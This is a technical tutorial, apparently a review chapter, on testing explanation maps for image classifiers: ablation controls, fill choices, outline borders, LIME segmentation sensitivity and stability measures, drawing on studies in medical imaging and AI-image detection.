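It helps to use two fills with different weaknesses. If layer masking and inpainting both lower the malignant probability by about 0.5, the fill is unlikely to have caused the drop. If black lowers it by 0.6 and inpainting by only 0.1, the black outline may have caused most of the change, or the inpainting network may have painted the lesion back. The tester can often find out which by looking at the inpainted image. If it contains only ordinary skin, the tester can apply the black fill to a region of the same size elsewhere and measure how much of the drop it reproduces.

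## Choosing controls for a region ablation

Even with a good fill, a drop in the score is weak evidence on its own that the classifier relied on the removed region. Suppose a tester removes the part of a lesion photograph that the explanation map highlights, and the predicted probability of malignancy falls by 0.30. If removing an equally large patch of ordinary skin lowers the probability by 0.25, the classifier was mostly reacting to the removal itself, and the content of the highlighted part accounts for only about 0.05 of the drop.

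The patch of skin is a control, a comparison ablation that shows how far the score would have fallen anyway. Different controls rule out different explanations for the drop:

| Control | What the tester removes | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Equal-area region elsewhere | A region of the same size that doesn't touch the one under test | The model reacts to the fill, or to losing that many pixels |
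| Random map | The top-ranked pixels of a map made of noise | Any ranking of the pixels would have done as well |
| Centred blob | The pixels nearest the middle of the image | The map succeeds only because subjects are usually in the middle |
| Edge map | The pixels where brightness changes most sharply | The map only traces outlines that anyone could find without the model |
| The map's top region outside the expert outline | Highlighted pixels that the expert left out | The model relies on something the map found and the expert missed |

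A control should match the region's shape as well as its area. Scattered small squares can cover as many pixels as a compact lesion, but they have far more border. Balasubramanian and Feizi found that scattered squares can also disrupt a prediction more. If there is room, moving a copy of the mask to another part of the image is therefore better than picking pixels at random.

The control region should also not overlap the region under test. Dadras, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding Image Composition with Label-Conditioned Visual Evidence*, asked people trained in art or design to mark the regions that give a photograph a "diagonal" or "centred" composition. Blurring the marked regions lowered a classifier's logit for that composition by 1.02 on average, compared with 0.16 for random regions of the same area. Filling the regions with the image's average colour instead gave drops of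 2.03 and 0.38.

The random regions had an average Dice of 0.28 with the marked ones. When two regions are the same size, Dice is the share they have in common, so more than a quarter of the typical control lay inside the marked region. Without that overlap, the difference would probably have been larger.

### Testing an expert's outline

Han and Kim (2026), in *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models*, compared a transformer, VideoMAE, with a convolutional network, R(2+1)D. Both models use ultrasound videos of the heart to estimate ejection fraction, the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat. The output is a number rather than a class, but an ablation works as it would for a logit.

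Researchers often judge the maps of such models by overlap, the share of the highlighted area that falls inside an expert's outline of the ventricle. An uninformative map would also partly overlap the ventricle by chance, and most researchers take this chance level to be the ventricle's share of the image. Han and Kim object that real maps aren't spread evenly, because they are based on the network's coarse grid. So they generated random maps on the same grid and scored them with the same code. The random maps' average overlap was 0.164 for adults and 0.124 for children. On the adult videos, the transformer's maps scored 3.55 times the chance level and the convolutional network's scored 4.20 times, which is 18% higher.

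Measuring the chance level is a sensible precaution, but here it may have given much the same result as calculating it from area. The value of 0.164 is about eight of the 49 cells in the seven-by-seven grid. Han and Kim attribute the lower value for children to their smaller ventricles, which an area calculation would also reflect.

The precaution matters more when maps favour part of the image for reasons unrelated to the outlined region. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models*, Asare (2026) compared maps from six brain tumour classifiers with experts' tumour outlines, using the tumour's share of the image area as the chance level. LIME and Integrated Gradients, a gradient-based method, put 1.4 to 3.0 times as much of their score inside the tumour as chance would. But if the brain fills 40% of a scan, a map that covers the brain evenly and ignores the black background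 scores 2.5 times chance without any information about the tumour. Random maps confined to the brain would have been a fairer comparison.

To find out whether their models used the ventricle, Han and Kim replaced it in every frame of the video. They filled it with pixels drawn at random from the rest of the ultrasound picture, which roughly preserves the picture's mix of brightness but destroys any structure. They did the same to an equal number of grid cells elsewhere and calculated

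$$u = |EF_{abl} - EF_0| - |EF_{ctl} - EF_0|$$

Here $EF_0$ is the prediction for the intact video, $EF_{abl}$ the prediction with the ventricle replaced and $EF_{ctl}$ the prediction with the control region replaced. For example, if these are 55%, 43% and 53%, then $u = 12 - 2 = 10$ percentage points, and replacing the ventricle changes the prediction six times as much as replacing the control region.

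The ratio was six for the convolutional network and two for the transformer. The two models therefore differed by a factor of three when measured by ablation, compared with 18% when measured by overlap.

Han and Kim also replaced the highlighted cells outside the ventricle, to check whether the transformer relied on something outside the outline and its maps showed this correctly. This sorts the videos into four groups, depending on whether the prediction responds to only the ventricle, only the other highlighted cells, both or neither. Only the highlighted cells outside the ventricle mattered in 3.3% of the transformer's videos and 4.8% of the convolutional network's, so this was true of very few videos. Neither region mattered in 62% of the transformer's videos, compared with 13% of the convolutional network's.

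In that 62%, the transformer's maps still overlapped the ventricle at 3.39 times the chance level, almost as much as in the full set. A doctor who saw the ventricle highlighted would reasonably conclude that the model had used it. Han and Kim tested whether higher overlap identifies the videos in which the model depends more on the ventricle. The AUC was 0.52 for the transformer, which is close to guessing, and 0.67 for the convolutional network.

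Children's videos also give reason for caution, because overlap and the ablation ratio changed in opposite directions. Compared with adults, the convolutional network's overlap rose to 4.71 times chance, which suggests that it relied more on the ventricle, but its ablation ratio fell from 6.0 to 3.4.

The exact ratios are less certain than they look, for three reasons:

- A model that reacts strongly to noise anywhere will have a low ratio even if it relies heavily on the ventricle. Changes of 12 and 6 points give a ratio of two, and so do changes of 2 and 1.
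- Han and Kim drew the control cells one by one, so these cells were often scattered, while the ventricle's cells lie together. If scattered noise disturbed the models more, the ratios are too low.
- Blood looks dark on ultrasound, and the replacement pixels came from outside the ventricle. The fill was therefore probably brighter than the ventricle, but about as bright as the tissue in the control region. Han and Kim interpret $u$ as dependence on the ventricle's structure, but it may also include dependence on its brightness.

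They also acknowledge that a model could get equivalent information from the heart muscle around the ventricle. Overlap can't settle any of these questions, because calculating it doesn't involve checking what happens to the prediction.

### Would the same test give the same answer twice?

Both the fill and the position of the control were random, so a large $u$ for one video could be luck. Han and Kim therefore measured every video in two separate batches of three draws. If $A$ and $B$ are a video's average $u$ in the two batches, the reliability is

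$$\lambda = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(A, B)}{\mathrm{Var}((A+B)/2)}$$

Real differences between videos raise the covariance because they appear in both batches, unlike differences due to the random draws. The reliability was between 0.90 and 0.98, so the draws caused at most about a tenth of the variation in the combined measurement.

This is a good result, and the check takes little enough work that most testers could copy it. But it detects only random error. A fill that always made the ventricle too bright would affect both batches in the same way, so the reliability would still be high.

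The choice of frames had a much larger effect than the random draws. The experts had outlined the ventricle in only two of the 32 frames. When Han and Kim replaced it in just those two frames, the transformer's prediction changed slightly less than when they replaced the control (a ratio of 0.95), and neither region mattered in 95% of the videos. The ventricle was still visible in the other 30 frames, so this test alone can't establish that the model ignored it.

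A still image can contain the same kind of redundancy. In the earlier example with two suspicious spots, removing one may barely change the output if the other remains. A tester who finds no effect from removing one region should therefore also try removing similar regions together.

### Comparing a map with maps that ignore the model

In *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) built a detector of AI-generated review photographs for an online marketplace and asked whether an explanation map could serve as evidence when a customer appeals. They accept a map as an explanation only if removing what it highlights lowers the detector's score more than removing what the best trivial control highlights, and the 95% interval for the difference lies entirely above zero.

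The trivial controls are random noise, a centred blob and an edge map. None of these uses the detector, so a map that can't beat them hasn't been shown to contain any information about it. The test blurs out regions in the order a map ranks them and averages the drop in the logit as regions are removed. The control to beat on this test was random noise.

The result depended on the detector. An early version classified 96 of 100 locally edited photographs as real, and no map beat the random one on those photographs. With the final version, twelve of seventeen maps beat the random one on 200 edited photographs, and eight did on 60 fully generated ones. The five that failed on the edited photographs were three variants of Grad-CAM and two maps that are not explanation methods, the centred blob and the edge map. Twelve of the fifteen explanation methods therefore passed.

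Kuturin and colleagues attribute the early failure to the detector's nearly constant output. If a model gives almost every photograph a strongly negative score for "fake", there is very little evidence of fakery for a map to show. Failure on a model that doesn't respond to the images is therefore a poor reason to reject an explanation method. Before comparing maps, a tester should check that removing some region, such as the whole edited object, changes the score at all.

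Passing the test is only weak evidence in a map's favour. Kuturin and colleagues describe their rule as necessary but not sufficient, and they used only blur as the fill in the main comparison. This may have helped occlusion, which had one of the largest advantages, because their version of it also works by blurring. On the early detector, switching the fill from blur to the average colour changed one method's advantage over the random map from −0.76 to +2.36. Both intervals included zero, so neither result shows that the method works, but the change of sign casts doubt on any ranking based on a single fill. Kuturin and colleagues didn't repeat this check on the final detector. The shared use of blur can't explain all the results, though, because a method that only combines the transformer's internal attention weights came third.

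The blob and the edge map compared much better with the explanation methods when Kuturin and colleagues instead measured overlap with the edited area. The highest point of the edge map fell inside that area in 65% of the photographs, compared with 60.5% for the best explanation method that produced a usable map for every photograph. On a measure that uses every pixel, the best such method scored 0.466 and the blob 0.462.

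The centered blob did well because many edits, especially the large ones, were near the middle of the image. It scored 0.925 on the largest edits, compared with 0.743 for the best method, but on small edits it scored 0.290 and the best method 0.336. However, removing the middle of a fully generated photograph lowered the detector's score less than removing random parts did. A map can therefore score very well on overlap without containing any information about the model.

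### A tiny median change and many flips

A control also needs a suitable summary of the changes across images. Kuturin and colleagues tested their final detector on 3,000 photographs, half real and half generated, under eight compression histories. For each photograph, they recorded the difference between the highest and lowest probabilities of "fake". Although 33% of the photographs crossed the decision threshold under at least one history, the median difference was only 0.0001, which alone would suggest that compression hardly mattered.

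The median and mean are compatible because the median describes only the photograph in the middle of the ranking. If there is no change for 67 of 100 photographs and a change of 0.99 for the other 33, the median is zero and the mean is about 0.33. The actual mean was 0.328, so the pattern was probably similar.

The detector was unstable mostly on generated photographs, 59.1% of which crossed the threshold. This implies that only about 7% of the real ones did. The median was low largely because the detector was steady on real photographs, but a marketplace needs it to be steady on generated ones too.

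This test changed the compression without moving any region borders, but moving a border could have the same effect. A median change near zero is reassuring only if the flip rate is also low, ideally within each class.

### How exact is the outline?

The controls so far assume that the outline marks the right pixels. In the edited photographs, it marks the area that someone asked an editing tool to change. Kuturin and colleagues compared the photographs before and after editing and found that the tools often changed pixels outside the outline as well. The median share of the changed area that lay outside the outline was 17.5% overall, 34.5% for OpenAI's gpt-image-2, and 1.14% and 0.19% for the other two tools. In 37 of the 368 photographs, more of the change fell outside the outline than inside it.

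If some edited pixels fall outside the outlined area, a map that correctly highlights them would lose points for overlap. Ablating the outlined area would also leave those pixels in place, so the detector's score might stay high even if the detector relied entirely on the edit.

Expert outlines have a milder version of this problem. In the composition study, the experts often chose the same region but drew its edge differently. Each expert's regions had an average Dice of 0.87 with the consensus of the other two, but agreement about the borders was only 0.75 on a similar scale. That was even though Dadras and colleagues counted borders as matching if they were within two pixels of each other, on images at most 256 pixels wide or high.

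A coarse grid can turn a small disagreement about a border into a large difference in what is ablated. Han and Kim's cells are 16 pixels wide, and a cell counts as part of the ventricle if the outline covers more than 20% of it. An outline that covers a strip four pixels wide along one side of a cell covers 25% of it, so the ablation removes the whole cell. If another expert draws the border two pixels further back, the coverage falls to 12.5% and the cell stays.

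One way to handle small border shifts is to score the border separately. Kuturin and colleagues divide the image into the core of the region, a ring around its border and everything outside, then record how much of the map's score falls in each zone. The ring extends inward and outward from the border by 1% of the image's shorter side. If most of the score fell in the ring, whether the map looked right would depend on which outline was used.

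The simplest check is to repeat the ablation with a slightly tighter and a slightly looser mask, adjusting the control's area to match. If $u$ is 9, 10 and 11 for the tighter, original and looser masks, the conclusion doesn't depend on the outline. If it is 2, 10 and 11, most of the evidence is probably near the rim, and any claim that the model uses the region has to specify where the region ends.

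### Does better overlap mean a more faithful map?

Some researchers train classifiers to produce better explanation maps, then report that the maps overlap more with expert outlines. Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026), in *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, tested whether such maps are also more faithful. They trained a network to recognise three types of brain tumour, once normally and once with an extra penalty for Grad-CAM maps that become inconsistent when the image is flipped or cropped.

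| | Ordinary training | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Highest point of the map inside the tumour | 27% | 36% |
| Share of the map's score inside the tumour | 11% | 18% |
| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Score for removing superpixels (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

Both measures of overlap improved, but the three ablation measures gave conflicting results. The new network scored better when pixels were restored in the map's order, the old one scored better when they were deleted in that order, and removing superpixels showed no difference between the two.

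These are small changes from one dataset and one random seed, so they don't show that the penalty made the maps less faithful. The maps also belong to two different networks, and the new one could be better at recognising tumours from partial images. Its probability would then fall more slowly during deletion and rise faster during insertion, whatever its maps are like, which would fit the results quite well. An equal-area control for each network would have helped separate the quality of the maps from the network's ability to classify partial images. The experiment still supports Akter and colleagues' main point that more overlap doesn't by itself make a map more faithful.

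The composition study supports the same conclusion, with a complication. Dadras and colleagues compared two automatic ways of selecting regions. One had access to the experts' answer and matched it with a Dice score of 0.67. The other used a template for each composition type and scored only 0.41. Yet blurring the template's regions lowered the classifier's logit more (0.71 versus 0.55). This may be because the template covered more of the image, since about half of its area lay outside the experts' region, compared with 7% for the other method. Blurring the whole photograph caused the largest drop of all.

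Poor overlap between the map and the tumour is just as hard to interpret. In Asare's tests, the highest point of the map fell inside the tumour in at most 25.5% of scans. Blacking out everything outside the brain lowered accuracy by only 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points, so the classifiers didn't need the background. They may have used parts of the brain other than the tumour, or the maps may have been wrong. Separately replacing the tumour and an equally large piece of healthy brain would help show which.

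Asare also blacked out the brain and left the background. The classifiers' accuracy fell to between 26% and 40% (guessing would give 25%). But simple classifiers trained on such images reached 84% to 88.5%, so the drop alone doesn't show that the background contains almost no information. The hole still showed the outline of the brain, which may partly explain their high accuracy.

### Can a map warn of a wrong prediction?

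Doctors might hope to catch a model's mistakes by noticing when its map highlights the wrong place. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, tested whether this works on chest X-rays. They trained a convolutional network and a vision transformer on images from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, at Stanford and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the models reported were wrong, so there were many errors to detect.

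For each finding, enrichment is the share of the map's score inside the chest divided by the chest's share of the image. A value of 1 means the map is spread evenly, and a higher value means it concentrates on the chest. The AUC then measures how well enrichment separates correct findings from wrong ones.

For the convolutional network, enrichment scored 0.48 at the training hospital and 0.62 in Hanoi. The model's confidence scored higher, at 0.65 and 0.69. Chapagai and colleagues then added enrichment to an error detector built from confidence measures at the training hospital, and the intervals rule out an improvement of more than 0.011 for either model at any site.

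In Hanoi, adding enrichment made the convolutional network's error detector worse by 0.023. At the training hospital, findings with more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to be wrong after accounting for confidence, so the detector used concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, concentration was instead a sign that a finding was correct. Much of this reversal probably came from a different mix of findings, since the relationship was weak at both sites for most individual findings. Refitting the detector with local labels didn't clearly help it catch wrong findings, although it did help with some that the models had missed.

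Chapagai and colleagues suggest that the results are poor because a confident false alarm comes from strong evidence for the disease, and that evidence is also usually in the chest. Their measure is also coarse, because it counts any attribution inside a region that covers the whole chest plus an eight-pixel margin. A finer measure might work better, but these results make it hard to defend the common practice of trusting a prediction because its map looks anatomically sensible.

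They also don't show that the maps were unfaithful, since a faithful map of a mistaken prediction can look perfectly reasonable.

### What to report

An ablation result is hard to interpret without at least the following:

- **The fill**, and whether the conclusion holds with a second one. For a video, this includes the number of frames changed.
- **The control**, including how it matches the region's area and shape, and whether it can overlap the region.
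- **The border tolerance**, in pixels of the image the model receives, with results for a tighter and a looser mask.
- **The repeats**, meaning the number of random fills and control positions per image, and how well separate batches agree.
- **An interval on the difference** between the region's effect and the control's, not just an interval for each.

An ablation study should subtract the control's score drop from the region's within each image before averaging. If removing the region lowers the score by 0.10, 0.30 and 0.60 in three images, and removing the control lowers it by 0.05, 0.25 and 0.55, the two sets of drops overlap heavily, but the region's drop is 0.05 larger in every image.

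The tester can draw images at random with replacement, recalculate the average difference, repeat this a few thousand times, and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If several images come from one patient, the tester should draw patients instead and include all of each patient's images, because near-copies of an image add little new evidence. Kuturin and colleagues' 368 edited photographs showed only 217 different scenes, and drawing scenes instead of photographs made the intervals 5% to 64% wider.

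## Checking whether the map depends on how the image was divided

An ablation test starts with a region that is already outlined. For region-based explanations, a segmentation algorithm usually draws the outlines. Most research on how the choice of algorithm affects the map uses LIME.

### How LIME builds a map

Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, describe LIME's default procedure for images:

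1. Divide the image into superpixels with Quickshift, an algorithm that groups pixels that are close together and similar in colour. A photograph typically ends up with about 60 superpixels.
2. Make 1,000 altered copies of the image. In each copy, switch every superpixel on or off at random, with equal chances. A superpixel that is off gets its own average colour.
3. Run the classifier on each copy and record the probability of the class to be explained.
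4. Fit a linear model that predicts this probability from which superpixels were on, giving more weight to copies that are closer to the original.
5. Paint each superpixel's coefficient over all of its pixels, or highlight only the superpixels with the highest coefficients, usually five.

The fourth step chooses the coefficients $\beta$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \pi_i \Bigl(f(x_i) - \beta_0 - \sum_j \beta_j z_{ij}\Bigr)^2$$

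Here $f(x_i)$ is the probability for copy $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is on in that copy and 0 if it is off. The weight $\pi_i$ depends only on the share of superpixels that are off. It is 0.87 when a quarter of them are off, 0.50 for half and 0.14 for three quarters. (LIME also adds a small penalty on large coefficients, which makes little difference with 1,000 copies.)

The borders are set in the first step and affect all the later ones. They determine which pixels are switched off together and where each region's score ends on the map. With the default fill, they also affect the replacement colour, because moving a border changes the superpixel's average colour.

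The map also varies by chance because the copies are random. According to *SLICE*, repeated runs on the same image and model can change a superpixel's rank and even the sign of its score. Garreau and Mardaoui prove that the scores converge to fixed values as the number of copies grows. But those values depend on the superpixels, so two segmentations can produce different maps however many copies are used.

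### A patch split between two superpixels

Suppose a dark patch adds 0.6 to a classifier's malignant score and a streak elsewhere in the lesion adds 0.4. Assume the effects are additive, so removing half of the patch lowers the score by 0.3. Garreau and Mardaoui show that for such a model, a superpixel's coefficient is the sum of its pixels' contributions.

In one segmentation, the patch lies inside one superpixel, which scores 0.6, and the streak lies inside another, which scores 0.4, so the patch ranks first. In a second segmentation, a border runs through the middle of the patch. Each half scores 0.3, and the streak now ranks first with 0.4. If the software highlighted only the top superpixel, the first map would show the patch and the second would show the streak.

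Each map correctly shows the effect of removing any one of its own superpixels. The two halves still add up to 0.6, but the ranking misleads because it compares a whole piece of evidence with half of another. Merging can mislead in the opposite direction, because four minor spots worth 0.15 each would outrank the streak if they shared a superpixel.

Real networks don't always add up evidence like this. Garreau and Mardaoui also study a detector that responds only if every pixel of a shape is bright enough. If a border splits the shape between two superpixels, each gets roughly half the score, even if only a sliver of it crosses the border. The table applies both results to the patch worth 0.6.

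| Position of the border | Additive effects | Classifier needs the whole patch |
|---|---|---|
| Patch inside one superpixel | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Patch split evenly | 0.30 and 0.30 | about 0.30 and 0.30 |
| 5% of the patch across the border | 0.57 and 0.03 | about 0.30 and 0.30 |

In the last row, a tiny border shift reverses the ranking against the streak only if the classifier needs the whole patch. Three superpixels would get about a quarter each, or 0.15, so their total would be about 0.45, which is less than 0.6. Most networks are probably between these two cases, since they can usually recognise something with a sliver missing.

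### Superpixels on scanned documents

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* tests nine ways of dividing scanned pages for LIME. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 on 320,000 pages in 16 classes, then explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms, which look alike and are often confused by the network. Some of the divisions came from two standard superpixel algorithms, Quickshift and SLIC. The others used a plain grid, boxes that a text-recognition program drew around the text, or those boxes with a grid covering the rest of the page. LIME filled the removed regions with black, and the number of altered copies ranged from 100 to 8,000.

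The study reports four measures. Consistency is the average rank correlation between repeated runs with the same segmentation but different random copies. Fit ($R^2$) measures how well LIME's linear model matches the classifier's outputs, where 1 is a perfect match. Insertion (higher is better) and deletion (lower is better) are the same kind of test as in the brain tumour study, but they use whole regions instead of pixels.

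| Segmentation | Consistency | Fit | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
| Text boxes only | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid only | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Boxes, rest of page as one region | 0.875 | 0.571 | 0.179 | 0.359 |
| Boxes and 4 × 4 grid | 0.843 | 0.328 | 0.522 | 0.133 |
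| Boxes and 10 × 10 grid | 0.763 | 0.244 | 0.389 | 0.084 |
| Boxes and 20 × 10 grid | 0.688 | 0.266 | 0.304 | 0.086 |
| Boxes and 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

The choice of segmentation strongly affected the scores. Text boxes alone did best on insertion and deletion and second best on consistency and fit. Quickshift, LIME's default, scored lowest on consistency and insertion.

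The evidence is less clear that following the document's layout improves consistency. The 4 × 4 grid, which ignores the text, was the most consistent division, and consistency fell steadily as the grids around the text boxes became finer. More regions mean more coefficients to estimate from the same number of copies. Consistency is also measured only between runs that share a segmentation, so a value of 0.975 doesn't show whether the map would change much if the grid moved by half a cell.

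The insertion and deletion scores aren't fully comparable across segmentations, because each test removed the regions of its own segmentation. In the segmentation with only text boxes, the paper between the boxes belongs to no region. If that paper stayed visible throughout the test, the classifier never received a mostly black page, and the missingness bias that also distorts LIME would have been smaller.

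The most practical result is that the choice of regions affected whether the maps revealed a known flaw in the dataset. Many pages carry an identification code that gives away the class, and earlier research found that networks rely on these codes for 25% to 50% of predictions. In a comparison of text-box and SLIC maps for 60 pages, the text-box map ranked the code first on 15. The SLIC map ranked it in the top five on only 5 of those 15, and its average rank on the other 10 was about 39. Someone who used only the SLIC maps would probably have missed the network's reliance on the code on most of those 15 pages.

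The researchers attribute the code's lower rank under SLIC to superpixels that merge it with the surrounding paper. Merging can't fully explain the lower rank, because blank paper contributes almost nothing in an additive model, so the merged superpixel would keep the code's full score. Splitting the code between superpixels would lower its rank, and so could the noise in estimating so many coefficients. The researchers also selected the 15 pages by the text-box ranking and don't report how often only SLIC ranked the code first. Covering the code on each page and rerunning the classifier would help show which map was right.

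Superpixels did better than a grid on ordinary photographs. Pihlgren and Främling (2024), in *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, tested over 300 combinations of segmentation, sampling and scoring on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They removed pixels from each image, once starting with the lowest-ranked and once with the highest-ranked, and measured the difference in average class probability between the two runs. With LIME's scoring, replacing a 7 × 7 grid with SLIC superpixels raised this difference from 15.0 to 17.4 percentage points. Keeping the grid but switching to SHAP's scoring changed it by only 0.4 points. Researchers who compare LIME with SHAP using a different segmentation for each may therefore be measuring mostly the effect of segmentation.

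### Testing LIME against a known answer

These studies had no correct map to compare LIME's maps with. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) solved this in *AttributionLab* by setting a network's weights by hand. Their network counts the pixels of certain colours and predicts the colour with the most. Each test image contains four coloured triangles, squares or circles on a plain background. Pixels of the predicted colour count in favour of the prediction, those of the other three colours count against it, and the background has no effect.

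They compared LIME's maps with this known answer using an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the map's score lies on relevant pixels) and recall (how much of the relevant area the map highlights). LIME did not reach 0.5 with segments from Felzenszwalb, an algorithm that groups pixels by the differences between neighbours. With Quickshift, it reached 0.5 but not 0.6. With Segment Anything, a large model trained to outline objects in all kinds of images, it reached both.

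This is strong evidence that segmentation alone can make LIME less faithful. Passing at an F1 of 0.6 is also better than it sounds, because even a segment that traced the winning shape perfectly would score only 0.67. About half of the pixels inside each shape have the background colour, so that segment would have a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.5.

However, the test suits Segment Anything unusually well, because all the evidence lies inside separate, brightly coloured objects. A classifier that relied on skin texture or the rim of a lesion could produce a different order.

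In an earlier comparison, *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME*, Schallner, Rabold and colleagues (2019) studied a network that detects malaria in images of blood cells. For 85 infected cells, they compared LIME's top superpixel with the area a person had marked as the parasite. They used the Jaccard coefficient, which divides the area two regions share by the total area they cover. Quickshift scored 0.52 with its default settings and 0.89 after tuning. Felzenszwalb scored 0.86, SLIC 0.96 and Compact-Watershed 0.98.

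Schallner and colleagues tuned the methods to maximise this same score, so the results show only how closely each method can match a human outline. The improvement in Quickshift still shows that an algorithm's settings can matter as much as the choice of algorithm.

### Better segments, or more of them

One remedy is to let an expert draw the segments. In *LIMEcraft*, the user outlines an area or uploads a mask, and the software divides the inside and outside separately, so no superpixel crosses the boundary. When the researchers added strong noise to ten images of handwritten digits, LIMEcraft's maps changed less than LIME's, partly because the digit's outer border stayed fixed. In a user study, 20 participants rated LIMEcraft's superpixel borders higher than LIME's, but disagreed about whether they would use the tool in future.

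Segments drawn by an expert depend on the expert knowing where to look. The researchers warn that people won't mark a lesion they haven't noticed. Experts can also miss shortcuts the classifier uses. For example, an expert who carefully outlines the lungs on a chest X-ray may leave a pacemaker in one large background segment. Hand-drawn segments also need the same border tests as any other mask.

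*Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) takes its segments from Segment Anything instead. It compares Segment Anything with four older algorithms on 100 photographs, with settings adjusted so that all five produced similar numbers of segments. With standard LIME, removing the highlighted segments changed the prediction for 72 photographs with Segment Anything and for 33 to 44 with the others. Segment Anything's highlighted segments also covered more of the image (17%, against 12% to 15%), which may explain some of the difference. Its results were hardly more consistent across repeated runs, with an average standard deviation of 0.010 in the coefficients, against 0.011 or 0.012 for the others.

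This approach assumes that the classifier relies on the objects and parts that the segmentation model separates. If Segment Anything returns a lesion as one segment, the map can't show that the classifier used only the lesion's rim. Knab and colleagues also discard segments smaller than 500 pixels (about 22 by 22) and assign their area to a neighbouring segment, which could hide a feature as small as an identification code. They acknowledge that older algorithms may work better when finding the meaningful features takes specialist knowledge.

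A third option is to average the maps from several segmentations. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *PAMI*, do this with four superpixel algorithms, each at several settings. Unlike LIME, their method keeps one superpixel visible at a time, blurs the rest of the image and uses the class probability as the score. They average because any single algorithm sometimes puts part of an object and part of the background in the same superpixel. The averaged maps look better in their examples, but the researchers don't separately measure the benefit of averaging.

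Averaging relies on the algorithms making different mistakes. If a lesion fades gradually into the skin, all four may put the border in the wrong place. The average also depends on which segmentations are included. In the example with the patch and the streak, the patch averages 0.45 across the two segmentations and the streak averages 0.40, so the patch ranks higher. Adding a third segmentation that also splits the patch lowers the patch's average to 0.40, tying it with the streak.

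Pihlgren and Främling instead soften the borders by giving each pixel a weighted average of the scores of nearby segments. With LIME and SLIC, this raised their measure from 17.4 to 18.2. The averaging makes the displayed map change gradually when a border shifts slightly, but it doesn't rejoin a patch that has been split between segments.

### A check with several segmentations and seeds

A reader with access to the classifier can test a LIME map directly:

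1. Keep the image, the class and the fill the same. Use one fixed fill colour, because the default changes with the borders.
2. Choose about five segmentations with similar numbers of segments. They should include at least two algorithms, different settings and a plain grid. If an expert outline exists, add it.
3. Run LIME on each segmentation with five random seeds, which gives 25 maps.
4. Compare the maps that share a segmentation. If their rankings differ, increase the number of altered copies until they agree. In Pihlgren and Främling's tests with up to 49 segments, LIME improved greatly between 50 and 400 copies and only slightly after that.
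5. For each pixel, count how often its segment ranks in the top three. Keep the areas that do so in at least 90% of the maps.

The cutoffs are a matter of judgement and are best chosen before looking at the maps. Suppose that, out of 25 maps, the patch ranks in the top three in 24, the streak in all 25 and a hair across the lesion in 9. The patch and the streak pass, and the hair doesn't. If the patch ranks above the streak in only 14 maps, the reader can say that both areas keep a high rank, but not which matters more.

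To compare the patch and the streak, the reader can outline each by hand as a single segment and run LIME again. In the additive example, this gives 0.6 and 0.4 regardless of where the other borders fall. An area that fails the check is also worth outlining by hand if it looks important, since every segmentation may have split it. An area that passes still needs an ablation with a matched control.

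## Separating an unstable map from an unstable model

Moving the border of an input mask can change the prediction as well as the map, whereas redrawing LIME's segments can change only the map. To tell whether the model or the explanation method caused the map to change, one has to measure and compare both changes.

### Formulas for map stability

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use a local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest change in the map relative to the change in the image:

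$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \in N(x)} \frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x')\|}{\|x - x'\|}$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the map for image $x$, written as a list of scores, $N(x)$ is a set of similar images, and the double bars denote the size of a difference. An estimate of 5 means that, for some image in $N(x)$, the map differs from $\phi(x)$ by five times as much as the pixels differ from those of $x$. No value is good or bad in itself, so Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola use the estimate only to compare explanation methods.

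Maximum sensitivity, which Yeh and colleagues proposed in 2019, leaves out the division. It is the farthest the map moves for any image within a distance $r$ of the original:

$$\max_{\|x' - x\| \le r} \|\phi(x') - \phi(x)\|$$

Neither formula includes the classifier's output. Relative stability, from *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues, 2022), does. Bhusal and colleagues use the version based on logits:

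$$\max_{x'} \frac{\left\| \dfrac{\phi(x) - \phi(x')}{\phi(x)} \right\|}{\max\left(\|z(x) - z(x')\|,\ \epsilon\right)}$$

The numerator is the relative change in the map, calculated score by score. The denominator is the change in the logits $z$, with a small floor $\epsilon$ to prevent division by zero. Despite the name, a lower value means a more stable map. Another version divides by the relative change in one of the network's internal layers.

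For border perturbations, the similar images are the few dozen made with redrawn masks, so a computer can try them all. In the Lipschitz estimate, it makes sense to divide by the border's movement in pixels rather than by the difference in pixel values. Blacking out a strip of pale skin changes the pixel values more than blacking out a strip of dark skin, so with the original formula the same change in the map would give a lower estimate on pale skin.

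It also helps to measure the map separately on the strip that changed and on the pixels visible under both masks. Some methods multiply the gradient by the pixel's value, so a pixel that turns black gets a score of zero whatever the model does.

If the border change also moves the crop, the tester has to line up the two maps before comparing them. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about flips and rotations: the map of a flipped image should match the flipped map of the original.

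### The same map change with two causes

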